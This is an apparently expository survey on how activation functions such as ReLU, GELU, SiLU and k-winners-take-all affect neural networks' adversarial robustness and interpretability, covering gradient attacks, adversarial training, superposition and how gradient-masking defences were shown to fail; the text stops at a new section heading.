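# How activation functions and other low-level design choices affect the robustness and interpretability of neural networks

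## Activation functions, adversarial examples and superposition

An activation function is the nonlinear function that each layer of a neural network applies after multiplying its inputs by its weights. Designers mostly choose one for accuracy and ease of training, but the choice may also affect two properties that matter for safety. Robustness is whether the network still answers correctly when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Interpretability is how well a person can work out what the network's internal units represent. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) addressed both. It introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs changed slightly to cause errors, and it questioned the practice of inspecting single units as if each had its own meaning.

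### What a layer computes

A layer takes a vector $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector of biases $b$, and applies the activation function $\sigma$ to each coordinate separately:

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

The next layer takes $h$ as its input. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$, while the designer fixes $\sigma$ in advance.

Without $\sigma$, extra layers would add nothing. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows why with a line of algebra. Feed the output $Wx + b$ of one such layer into a second, with weights $V$ and biases $c$, and the result is

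$$V(Wx + b) + c = VWx + (Vb + c)$$

Without an activation function between them, any number of linear layers can compute only what one could, because the product of matrices is another matrix. For example, a layer that computes $2x + 1$, followed by one that computes $3h - 4$ on its output $h$, gives $6x - 1$, a straight line. With the function $\max(0, \cdot)$ between them, the output stays at $-4$ until $x$ reaches $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, then rises with slope 6. A network combines many such bends to form curved boundaries between classes.

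Zhao restates a classical theorem that a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, as long as its activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. A wide enough network can therefore approximate the same functions with any of the common activation functions. If the choice among them affects robustness or interpretability, it must do so by changing which solutions training reaches or how large the network needs to be.

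In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the activation function is in the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. An MLP layer uses $W_1$ to expand the vector $h$ at each position of the text into a much longer one, applies the activation function $\sigma$, and uses $W_2$ to project the result back, giving $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h + b_1) + b_2$. The layer's neurons are the coordinates just after the activation function.

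### ReLU, GELU and SiLU

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The two best-known smooth alternatives, the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) and the sigmoid linear unit (SiLU, also called Swish), multiply the input by a factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1. GELU's factor is $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal random number falls below $x$. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) derives GELU as the average output of a random switch that keeps the input with probability $\Phi(x)$ and otherwise replaces it with zero. SiLU's factor is the sigmoid function, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The two activation functions are similar, and the survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) gives $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.702x)$ as an approximation to GELU.

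| | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | $\max(0, x)$ | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | $x/(1+e^{-x})$ |
| Value at −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| Value at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value at 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| Slope at −1 | 0 | −0.083 | 0.072 |
| Slope at 0 | jumps from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slope at 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.928 |
| Second derivative at 0 | undefined | 0.798 | 0.5 |
| Second derivative at −1 and 1 | 0 | 0.242 | 0.302 |

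ReLU is $0$ for negative inputs and $x$ for positive inputs, so its graph has a corner at zero, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. GELU and SiLU round off this corner, and their slope at zero is one half. Both are smooth as *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) defines the term, meaning that their first derivatives are continuous everywhere.

The second derivative of an activation function measures how sharply the function bends, and its largest absolute value is the function's curvature. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) uses an adjustable version of Swish, $x/(1+e^{-\alpha x})$, whose curvature is $\alpha/2$, reached at $x = 0$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives SiLU, with a curvature of one half. As $\alpha$ grows, the slope rises from near 0 to near 1 over a shorter interval, and the function approaches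 ReLU as its curvature increases without bound. Designers can choose any curvature along the way by setting $\alpha$.

The choice of activation function makes a modest difference to ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured a median error of 20.74% with GELU and 21.77% with ReLU. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the figures were 7.89% and 8.16%. In their tests, SiLU did worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU.

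### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$ that the network gets wrong even though the change $\delta$ stays within a fixed budget. For images, the budget usually limits how much each colour value may change. A common limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 255-step scale of a colour channel, which people often cannot see. The limit specifies what the attacker may change, but Zhao cautions that it only approximates what people would judge to be a similar picture. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* found that examples made against one network were often misclassified by another trained with different settings, or even on different images, so the weakness is not specific to one set of weights.

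Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of networks. A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a neuron has 3,072 inputs, one for each colour value of a 32-by-32 image, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If each input moves by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects add up and the weighted sum shifts by about 0.96. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017. The deliberate change therefore has about 55 times the effect of random noise of the same size, and this ratio grows with the number of inputs. This is one reason to suspect that the activation function contributes to the problem, since ReLU is exactly linear on either side of zero.

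The same reasoning yields an attack. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network with weights $\theta$ is on input $x$ with correct label $y$. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each input value, the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, moves every value by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in that direction, in a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

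If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, no change within the budget could do more damage. Since it is not, projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

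The activation function affects all of these gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient at the input is a product of weight matrices and activation slopes, with each neuron contributing its slope $\sigma'(z)$ as a factor. For a ReLU neuron, this factor jumps from 0, which blocks the signal, to 1 as the neuron's input rises above zero. With GELU or SiLU, it changes gradually.

Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, and the network appears more robust than it is. Partly for this reason, researchers now rely on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced. Two are versions of PGD that need no hand-tuning. The other two, FAB and Square Attack, search in different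 ways, and Square Attack uses no gradients. A network's robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under all four attacks, while its clean accuracy is measured on unchanged images. The measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might find more errors.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

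$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the budget allows, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the data. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice training alternates between two steps. For each batch of images, FGSM or PGD generates attacked images using the current network, and then an ordinary training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those images. This process uses gradients both to build the examples and to learn from them, so the shape of the activation function has more opportunity to help or harm than in ordinary training.

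Adversarial training has drawbacks. Mądry and colleagues found that networks needed considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images, and their CIFAR-10 network still reached only 46% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training with a one-step attack increases computation by about half, according to Xie and colleagues, and each further step adds more. It also tends to lower accuracy on clean images. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a standard 50-layer network with ReLU scored 76.8% after ordinary training and 68.8% after adversarial training.

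### Features as directions, and why some axes are special

Interpretability researchers want to know where in a layer's values a network keeps a given piece of information. They usually assume that each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of those values. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes a layer's vector as a sum, $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is its strength. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". This description is approximate, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists a number of representations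 that do not fit it.

Whether we should expect these directions to coincide with single neurons depends on the operations around the layer. Suppose two matrices follow one another with nothing in between, so that the network computes $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_1$ with $MW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2M^{-1}$ changes the intermediate values from $W_1x$ to $MW_1x$ but leaves the output unchanged, because $M^{-1}M$ cancels. Nothing distinguishes one set of axes in this intermediate space from another, so an investigator has no reason to look along the coordinates, which correspond to single neurons.

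A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately removes most of this freedom. For example, ReLU turns the vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$, so the rotation changes the result. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that ReLU, GELU and SiLU still allow neurons to be reordered, and ReLU also allows them to be rescaled, but none of the three allows them to be rotated. A space has a privileged basis when the architecture singles out a set of axes in this way. The neurons of an MLP layer have one, but the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to, is usually treated as having none.

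A privileged basis makes it reasonable to look for meaning in single neurons, but does not guarantee that they have any. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested whether the activation function draws representations towards its axes. Bird trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, using activation functions that act along directions other than the usual coordinates. One network had 24 neurons and applied tanh along 48 directions. He swept a narrow cone through the space and counted how many of the layer's vectors fell inside it. The vectors were not clustered before training, but training made them cluster around the new directions and not around the ordinary coordinates.

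This is good causal evidence, but it comes from small networks from which Bird deliberately removed other influences. He notes that normalisation, regularisation and the choice of optimiser may also privilege particular axes. Clustering along an axis also does not show that the axis represents something a person would recognise.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the example of a vision neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one concept monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons are especially common in language models. They make a network harder to interpret, because knowing that a neuron is active does not show which of its meanings applies.

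One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. With more features than neurons, most features must spread across several neurons, and most neurons must take part in several features. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with each other. If the directions of two features have a cosine of 0.1, a feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.1 in the other. When features are sparse, meaning each is rarely present, few are active together and the false readings stay small.

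The activation function has two opposing effects here. It privileges the neuron axes, which encourages features to line up with neurons. But it can also filter out interference, which makes crowding less harmful. For example, subtracting 0.1 before a ReLU turns the false reading above into zero, while a genuine reading of 1 survives as 0.9. It is hard to predict from the formula alone which effect will be stronger.

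Researchers also have not settled whether superposition explains what they see in large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. An activation function designed to reduce superposition might therefore leave some polysemanticity in place.

The most widely used remedy leaves the network alone and decodes its values afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that rewrites a layer's vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder computes a strength $f_i$ for each dictionary entry, using a ReLU to keep it at or above zero. A decoder then adds up the entries' directions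 $d_i$ in proportion to those strengths. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards accuracy and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards using few entries. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, and fewer than 300 were active on average for each token, or piece of text. Many entries corresponded to recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But the reconstructions in their three dictionaries were only guaranteed to capture 65% of the variance in the layer's values, and about 65% of the largest dictionary's entries never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

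Since decoding a network after training is laborious and incomplete, an alternative is to build networks whose neurons are readable from the start. *Softmax Linear Units*, which tried a new activation function in language models for this purpose, argues that many architectures may perform about equally well yet differ greatly in how easily people can reverse-engineer them. But if, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, a layer crowds its features together because the additional features improve its predictions, then an activation function that prevents the crowding ought to make those predictions worse. Improving robustness poses a similar difficulty, since adversarial training already lowers accuracy on clean inputs and requires larger networks. Can changing only the activation function make a network more robust or readable, and how much capability is lost by doing so?

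## Activations that hide the gradient

Early attempts to gain robustness from activations alone changed how neurons respond so that gradient-based attacks would fail. In two well-documented cases the attacks did fail, and measured robust accuracy rose. But the adversarial examples still existed, and other researchers soon found them with small changes to the attack. These cases are a large part of why researchers now check any claim of robustness for gradient masking.

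### Saturated networks

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to neurons that add up many small effects linearly. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, pointed out that biological neurons mostly don't add inputs this way. Only some 10 to 100 inputs can add up linearly. The branches that collect a neuron's inputs behave like switches, with a voltage either far below or far above a threshold, so a small disturbance should rarely flip one. Nayebi and Ganguli kept the usual sigmoid and ReLU functions but trained their networks so that most neurons would be saturated, meaning that they operate where the function is flat. The sigmoid is nearly flat where its output is close to 0 or 1, and ReLU is flat for all negative inputs.

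To push neurons into these regions, they added a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \phi_c(h_i^l)$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the input to neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and $\phi_c$ grows as that input moves away from a flat region. For ReLU, $\phi_c(z)$ is $\max(0, z)$. For the sigmoid, $\phi_c$ is the sigmoid's slope, which is largest at zero. The weight $\lambda$ increases gradually during training.

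On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinary sigmoid network had 0% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and an adversarially trained one had 81.71%. The saturated network scored 94.43% under the same attack and 97.01% on clean images, although its training included no adversarial examples. A saturated convolutional network reached 98.45% under attack. Nayebi and Ganguli attributed this robustness to the geometry of the trained networks, which mapped different digits to widely separated clusters and had outputs that barely changed as the input moved.

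Rounding can also turn a saturated sigmoid's tiny positive slope into exactly 0. To evaluate the sigmoid at 17, software adds $e^{-17}$, about 0.00000004, to 1 and divides 1 by the result. In the common 32-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so the sum rounds to 1 and the sigmoid's output $s$ is exactly 1. Software then computes the slope as $s(1-s)$, which is 0. Because such slopes are factors in the gradient at the input, that gradient can be exactly 0 too. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM then leaves the image unchanged.

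Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, showed that this was happening. They trained their own three-layer saturated networks and obtained similar robustness under FGSM, 96.6% with the sigmoid and 98.0% with ReLU. In the sigmoid network, however, 98.2% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM did not change them.

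Brendel and Bethge solved this by computing the gradient on a slightly altered network. They reduced the sigmoids' gain, the factor that multiplies each sigmoid's input. For example, halving an input of 20 lowers the output only from 1 to 0.99995, but raises the computed slope from 0 to about 0.000045. That slope is large enough for FGSM, which uses only the sign of the gradient. When they fed the resulting images to the original network, its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. In the ReLU network, the softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities in the final step, was saturated instead. Computing the gradient with scaled-down scores cut accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

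Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would defeat Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks. Those networks had also resisted iterative attacks, which Brendel and Bethge did not test. But their replicas matched the published behaviour closely, and a zero starting gradient stops an iterative attack just as it stops FGSM. The original results therefore gave no good reason to think that saturation had removed the adversarial examples.

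### Obfuscated gradients

The same problem soon turned up in many other defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets the defences' designers had chosen. The other two used forms of adversarial training. One of them was the defence by Mądry and colleagues, whose claims held up.

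Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defence's design rather than from what the network happens to learn. They distinguish three kinds and give a different countermeasure for each.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step has no usable slope, or numerical errors corrupt it | Use a smooth substitute for that step when computing the gradient |
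| Stochastic | Random choices made at test time change the gradient from run to run | Average the gradient over many runs |
| Vanishing or exploding | A very long computation shrinks the gradient to nothing or makes it enormous | Re-express the input so that the gradient can bypass the long computation |

Shattered gradients are the main concern with activation functions, and saturated networks have them because they are numerically unstable. Attackers get around shattered gradients with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. Rounding is a step function, so its slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. BPDA rounds as usual when it computes the network's output, but treats the slope of the rounding function as 1 when it computes the gradient, since a rounded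 value is close to the original. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little and the attack still succeeds.

### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) knew of this work and still thought that hiding the gradient could succeed. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, they proposed making adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated", because removing them seemed to reduce accuracy. They thought earlier defences had failed because attackers could approximate the hidden gradient, so they wanted an activation function too discontinuous for any approximation to be good enough.

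Their choice, k-winners-take-all or k-WTA, looks at a whole layer at once. It keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The designer sets a sparsity ratio $\gamma$, and a layer with $N$ values keeps $k = \lfloor \gamma N \rfloor$ of them. At $\gamma = 0.1$, nine values in ten become zero. Other researchers later used the same function to make language models easier to interpret.

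A five-number example shows how k-WTA differs from ReLU. With $k = 2$, the vector $(0.90,\ 0.20,\ 1.50,\ -0.40,\ 0.85)$ becomes $(0.90,\ 0,\ 1.50,\ 0,\ 0)$. If the first value falls by 0.03 and the last rises by 0.03, the last overtakes the first and the output becomes $(0,\ 0,\ 1.50,\ 0,\ 0.88)$. If a neuron in the next layer has weight 2 on the first value and −2 on the last, their joint contribution jumps from 1.80 to −1.76. With ReLU it would move only from 0.10 to −0.02. The k-WTA output jumps because k-WTA can switch off a neuron whose value is large, whereas a ReLU neuron switches off only when its value reaches zero.

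Xiao and colleagues argued that these jumps are everywhere in the space of inputs. They proved a theorem about a single layer with $m$ inputs, $l$ neurons, random weights and zero biases. Multiplying an input by a positive number does not change which neurons win, so the theorem concerns changes of direction. It measures the part of the change perpendicular to the input, and squares its length relative to the input's own. With probability at least $1 - 2^{-m}$, every change for which this quantity is at least $\beta$ produces a different set of winners, provided the layer is wide enough:

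$$l \ge \Omega\left(\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\right)$$

Here $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". As the layer gets wider, a smaller change is guaranteed to alter the winners. In a wide layer, a gradient computed at one point is therefore valid only in a tiny region around it.

The theorem gives only limited support for robustness because it describes networks with random weights rather than trained ones. It also shows only that the winners change, which doesn't guarantee that the network's answer stays correct. Inputs near these jumps could still be misclassified.

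The discontinuities do not ruin training, even though training also relies on gradients, in this case with respect to the weights. Xiao and colleagues gave two reasons. First, in a sufficiently wide layer, the sets of winners for different training examples hardly overlap, so training can adjust the weights that matter for one example without much effect on the others. Second, the training loss is a sum over many examples, and a small change in the weights alters the winners for only a few of them, so the resulting jumps are negligible in the total. In practice, training converged slowly when $\gamma$ was 0.2 or less. For the smallest ratios, Xiao and colleagues started with a larger ratio and reduced it in small steps, with two passes over the data at each.

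On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, the k-WTA network had 13.1% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, compared with 0% for ReLU. With adversarial training, k-WTA reached 50.7% and ReLU 43.6%. Using k-WTA instead of ReLU lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 percentage points without adversarial training and 4.6 with it. In a test for gradient masking, adversarial examples made on separately trained networks did less damage than gradient attacks on the k-WTA network itself, which seemed to rule masking out.

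### Averaging over the jumps

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reviewed thirteen recent defences and defeated all of them. The designers had tested almost all of these defences with tailored attacks. The review included k-WTA because it masks gradients on purpose, and its success would have contradicted the view that masking is always a flaw.

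They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction from an image. As the input changed by at most 0.1%, the loss stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, and stayed constant again. The gradient is the slope of one plateau and gives no information about the next jump.

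Their solution was to average. At each step, the attack adds random noise $\delta_j$ to the image, with a standard deviation of 8/255, and combines the gradients at the resulting points:

$$g(x) \propto \sum_{j}\big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j, y) + \nabla_x L(x-\delta_j, y)\big]$$

The noise spreads the samples over many plateaus, so the peculiarities of individual plateaus largely cancel. k-WTA networks can be trained for a similar reason, because jumps that are large for one point are small in a sum over many. The attack uses only standard tools, but with 20,000 noisy copies per step and 100 steps, it needs about two million gradients per image.

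| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, Xiao and colleagues | Robust accuracy, Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | not tested |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Tramèr and colleagues quote the claim for the adversarially trained network as 50.0%, a slight difference that does not affect the result. They also explain that the check with separately trained networks was misleading because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside, so adversarial examples made on one often fail on the other. They estimate that even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time and can seldom refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

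The last row of the table is the most damaging because adversarial training normally gives real protection, but gave almost none with k-WTA. The likely reason is that adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used to generate its training images. On a k-WTA network, PGD moves among plateaus and returns images only somewhat harder than the originals. The network learns to handle these but remains defenceless against the worst cases. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in other defences, though they did not retrain the k-WTA network with their stronger attack to confirm the explanation. If this explanation is right, an activation function that makes gradients more informative should improve adversarial training. Xie and colleagues took this opposite approach with smooth activations.

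In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested k-WTA against an attacker who cannot see the network's weights. The attacker submits images to the defended network, records its answers, trains a copy on them, and uses the copy to make adversarial examples. In almost all cases, k-WTA did about as well against this attack as a network with no defence, or slightly worse. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the small deficit on CIFAR-10 to differences between two software libraries and not necessarily to k-WTA itself.

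### How to detect a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs. Each is a result that should be impossible if the attack works properly.

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack has more freedom, so it must have got stuck.
- A black-box attack, which does not use the network's weights, succeeds more often than a white-box attack, which does.
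- An attack with no budget limit fails on some images. An attacker who can replace the whole image should always be able to cause an error.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points, finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) measured many of these quantities on CIFAR-10 networks. Three of the networks illustrate healthy and suspicious results. The first two were adversarially trained, one with PGD at 8/255 and the other with FGSM at 16/255, and the third uses a published defence called Adversarial Interpolation. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the loss at random nearby points.

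| Accuracy | PGD-trained | FGSM-trained | Adversarial Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 66.0% | 71.0% | 91.5% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 35.0% | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 29.5% | 0.0% | 73.5% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| PGD, no limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| SPSA, 8/255 | 39.0% | 1.0% | 73.0% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 39.0% |

The PGD-trained network behaves as expected. Stronger attacks and larger budgets lower its accuracy, and the black-box attack does less damage than PGD. The FGSM-trained network is more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, yet PGD reduces its accuracy to zero. It has learned to resist only the attack used in its training, which shows that masking can arise without an unusual activation function. With Adversarial Interpolation, doubling the budget lowers accuracy by only 3.5 points, and even unlimited changes leave 4% of the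 images correctly classified. AutoAttack still lowers its accuracy to 39.0%, so the defence appears to have some robustness, but much less than its accuracy under PGD suggested. Gomes concludes that masking is a matter of degree and that a pass-or-fail test leaves out useful information.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies one of these checks, comparing SPSA with PGD, to a different family of models, which classify an input by its similarity to stored examples. It finds masking in only one type, which uses the Laplace measure of similarity. This measure has a sharp corner where the distance between two examples is zero, but four other types of model that also use it showed no masking. A lack of smoothness is therefore a reason to run the check, but isn't enough to conclude that a model masks its gradient.

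AutoAttack is a useful standard, but it can miss gradient masking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues studied a defence that adds random noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. One step sorts the predictions and keeps only the value at one rank for each class, which hides gradients much as k-WTA does. Under AutoAttack, the defence kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to about 11% by replacing the sorting step with a plain average when computing the attack and averaging the gradient over the defence's randomness.

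Two tests that need little compute would have revealed the problem. The first plots the loss around an image, and here the plot showed a surface full of spikes. The second retrains the network's final layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. That attack found these guaranteed examples only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support a claim of robustness. The defence's readable gradients had also been cited as evidence of robustness, since an attack aimed at the class "cat" produced cat-like features. These gradients were real, but they did not make the network robust. Attacks need checking as well. An error in the first version of this evaluation allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, and the figures here come from the corrected version.

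### Spiking and quantised networks

The same doubts now surround spiking neural networks, which researchers are developing for low-power chips. A spiking neuron accumulates input over time and outputs 1 when the total passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. This activation function is a step, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the slope does not exist. To train such a network, engineers keep the step in the forward computation and replace its slope with a smooth bump, called a surrogate gradient. A common choice is

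$$g(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha x\right)^2\right]}$$

where $x$ is the distance from the threshold and $\alpha$ sets the sharpness. Attackers need a surrogate too, and face a dilemma in choosing it. A sharp bump imitates the step more closely but fades quickly. At a distance of 1 from the threshold, $g$ is 0.092 with $\alpha = 2$ and only 0.010 with $\alpha = 20$. A wide bump keeps the gradient alive but describes a different function.

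Many evaluations reused the surrogate from training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can make attacks ineffective, and tries several surrogates until one succeeds. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) also used this kind of combined attack, with 20 steps of PGD. An earlier defence, SNN-RAT, kept only 10.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under it.

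Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a more systematic remedy in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*. Their attack tracks how far each neuron typically is from its threshold and uses the sharpest surrogate that keeps its gradient from fading too much. Even with these better gradients, PGD failed to converge after hundreds of steps, so they also designed an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. The combined attack succeeded substantially more often across several training methods, architectures and types of neuron. They conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks.

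Other papers report that their spiking networks pass the usual checks for gradient masking. The defence in *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) shows none of the five warning signs, and its accuracy falls to 0% at some larger budgets, as expected without masking. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) finds that one undefended architecture rivals several dedicated defences. It attributes this to gradients in which most entries are zero, and argues from the size of the gradients that masking is not the cause. Neither result settles whether masking is present, because FGSM and PGD can look normal relative to each other if they share the same poor surrogate gradient, and a gradient full of zeros may reflect the surrogate more than the network's true sensitivity.

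The training method can also mislead attackers. Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, studied networks whose training sends error signals back through fixed random matrices instead of the network's own weights. An attack that uses the same random matrices gets a poor direction, so the network looks robust. Lin and Sengupta copied the weights into an identical network, computed gradients through the actual weights, and obtained much stronger attacks. They consider this a source of obfuscation outside the three established kinds.

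Quantised networks, which store values with few bits to save memory and time, also contain steps without a usable slope. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that rounding can make a heavily quantised model appear resistant to simple gradient attacks, and that attackers can get around this by crafting the attack on a full-precision copy. How much this matters seems to depend on how coarse the rounding is. *AERIAL* (2026) tested 8-bit networks that classify recordings of brain activity. Direct attacks reduced one network's accuracy to 22.57%, and attacks crafted on its full-precision version reduced it to 22.78%. If rounding had hidden the gradient, the second attack should have reduced accuracy clearly more than the first.

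*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) examined networks that convert their inputs to bits and look up stored patterns instead of multiplying by weights. The attack generated FGSM examples using a conventional network as a stand-in. Of the examples that fooled the stand-in, only 3.87% also fooled the target when it used one bit per input value, compared with 23.61% when it used six. The one-bit network could be more robust, or the stand-in could approximate it less well. Low transfer rates don't show which explanation is right, for the reason Tramèr and colleagues gave for k-WTA.

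## Smooth activations in adversarial training on ImageNet

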